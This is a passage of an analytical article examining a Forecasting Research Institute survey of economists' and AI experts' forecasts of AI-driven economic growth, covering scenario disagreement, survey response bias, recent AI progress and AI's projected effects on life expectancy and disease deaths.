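Neither of the survey's two periods includes the years from 2030 to 2044, which matter most for a forecast for 2036. Karger and colleagues fill the gap with a straight line between the two periods. But one economist pointed out that AI should add most to growth while industries are adopting it and less once they have finished. A boom that began in 2032 and ended in 2042 would therefore not show up in the survey answers.

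A shorter version of the survey, given in February 2026 to a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, may come closer. According to McCluskey, who took part, its later question covered the whole period from 2030 to 2050. The median economist on that panel forecast 3.0% overall and 4.0% in the rapid scenario.

### Why large advances bring small growth

Economists' most common explanation was that firms take years to adopt new technology, as they did with electricity. They estimate that generative AI assisted about 3% of working hours in 2024 and expect it to assist 10% in 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario, in which AI could do most jobs better than people.

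Many also expected other forces to reduce growth, including trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. Some thought shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres and power plants, would cap growth however capable the models became.

Another reason is that fewer people would work. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050. That would reduce annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points, which helps explain why they forecast 4.0% annual growth in output per hour by 2050 but only 3.5% in GDP. Some people would stop working because they lost jobs they wanted, while others might be rich enough to prefer leisure, which GDP does not count.

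A few economists thought rapid progress could also lead to war, social unrest or loss of control over AI. These risks lower the average forecast for the rapid scenario even if AI is no less capable.

McCluskey objects to the first of these explanations in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). He argues that AI able to run a business could found new companies staffed mostly by AI, which would replace older firms before they could reorganise. This is the strongest reason to think proactive AI would spread faster than electricity did. New firms would avoid retraining staff and renegotiating jobs, but they would still need customers, permits and buildings. No one has yet shown that AI-run companies can compete on a large scale.

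### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' growth forecasts up to 2030 into four parts.

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
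| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

Economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how much rapid AI progress would raise growth, and less because they disagree about how likely it is. A quarter of economists give the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter give it about 7% or less. Forecast growth is 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so moving 13 points of probability from slow to rapid raises a growth forecast by less than 0.2 points. But when economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts run from 2.9% to 4.5%,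 a range of 1.6 points.

The method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it wrongly counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. A quarter of economists give the slow scenario a probability of 60% or more, and a quarter give it 17% or less. But growth is only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario, so shifting 43 points of probability between the two changes a growth forecast by about a quarter of a point. Correcting the method would weaken the finding for 2030 but not reverse it.

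The finding is less secure for 2050 because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two people who assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in the 2040s. McCluskey expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and rapid scenarios. An economist who expected progress to stall in 2031 would forecast much lower growth, and the analysis would count the difference as a disagreement about economics rather than AI.

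### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and their final sample included 121 economists and AI experts (2.5%). The response rate was lowest among staff at AI companies, who completed 30 surveys from about 2,200 invitations. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, but McCluskey suspects that those who expected AI to have the most impact were too busy to take part. The sample could also be biased in the other direction, since people with strong views about AI may be more willing to spend a day describing them.

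The institute calls the 69 economists "leading", but only two came from its group of well-known economists, and 42% had fewer than 1,000 citations. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to answers from experienced and North American economists, who were under-represented, and this slightly lowered the growth forecasts. If the economists who declined the invitation have different beliefs about AI, weighting can't correct for that, because nobody knows what they believe.

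In the February panel, 126 AI experts forecast growth of 4.0% up to 2030 in the rapid scenario, close to the 3.7% in the main survey. The panel also included 51 computer scientists, who forecast 5.0%. This suggests that a different mix of experts could raise the forecast by a percentage point or two, but probably not to the rates that McCluskey and some people in the AI industry expect.

Respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently in graphs beside the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and could test it by hiding the graphs from a random half of respondents.

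### What the medians hide

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a typical economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress is 1.0% to 7.0%. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts, the range also reflected disagreement between economists, and its upper limit rose to 8.4%.

AI experts think high growth is much more likely. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them expect growth of 10% or more by 2050. In their overall forecasts, which allow for slower AI progress, a quarter still see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth that high.

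McCluskey gave the February panel his own forecast of 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%. At 32%, the economy would be about 258 times as large after twenty years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%. If one member of a group of 35 raised a forecast from 3% to 32%, the median would stay the same and the average would rise by 0.8 points. The average is not necessarily better, since one mistaken person can distort it. Anyone preparing for very fast growth would find it more useful to know how likely people think it is, which the survey's medians do not show.

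### Since the survey closed

AI has improved quickly since February 2026, and some of the abilities in the moderate scenario may arrive well before 2030. The scenario requires AI to do nearly all freelance coding jobs that take five days, or about 40 hours. At the growth rates METR has measured, AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, would reach 40 hours between the spring of 2027 and the end of 2028, though a good freelancer would still be more reliable. The robots in the scenario could take much longer.

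Forecasts have already begun to shift. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance in the main survey and 20% on the February panel, although the two groups contained different people. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) also reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

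Being wrong about benchmarks doesn't necessarily make these experts wrong about growth. If the economists knew the rapid scenario would happen, their answers imply that they would raise their growth forecast for the years up to 2030 from 2.5% to 3.3%. A larger error would have to come from their beliefs about how such AI affects the economy, which neither benchmarks nor the superforecasters' record on geopolitics can test.

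People who underestimated AI because they relied too much on past trends may have underestimated economic growth for the same reason. Overall, economists expect output per hour to grow by 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029, and by 3.2% a year in the rapid scenario. So far, though, growth has been close to the lower figure. If growth in 2026 is near 2.1%, productivity would have to grow by 3.9% a year for the next three years to match the rapid forecast.

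The institute plans to find out whose forecasts were most accurate, but its questions about 2030 won't be settled for years. Shorter-term questions would give results sooner. Forecasters could predict what share of firms will let AI complete a given kind of work without human approval within a year, and how much output those firms will gain. Growth forecasts for 2036 would deserve more weight if they came from people who did well on these questions.

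### Longer lives

GDP growth doesn't measure much of what AI could do for health. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a further round of the panel, held in June and July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Life expectancy here means how long a newborn would live on average if each age group's death rate stayed at that year's level, so a new treatment would raise it as soon as it reduced deaths.

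A gain of 16 years by 2100 would be only slightly faster than past progress. Life expectancy rose by 13 years between 1946 and 2023, the same length of time as from 2023 to 2100. Rapid AI would add an average of 2.1 years per decade, compared with 1.7 in the past and 0.8 in the slow scenario. That is about 1.2 times the past rate, and it would leave the lifespan of 150 years that Amodei hopes for far off. Life expectancy would rise more than two and a half times as fast as in the slow scenario, because the experts expect ordinary progress to slow down.

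Experts also expect deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall further if AI progresses rapidly. About 2.5 million people died of these diseases in 2023. The median forecast for 2050 is 500,000 deaths with rapid AI progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Many of them doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from reaching patients. Several thought AI could save more lives by making poor countries richer.

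The same experts estimate that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. If a user pays $20 a month, GDP would leave out $430 of the current benefit. Heavy users push the average up, and the figure is a prediction of what people would say, so it is weak evidence of AI's value. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters expect life satisfaction to barely change. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advances.
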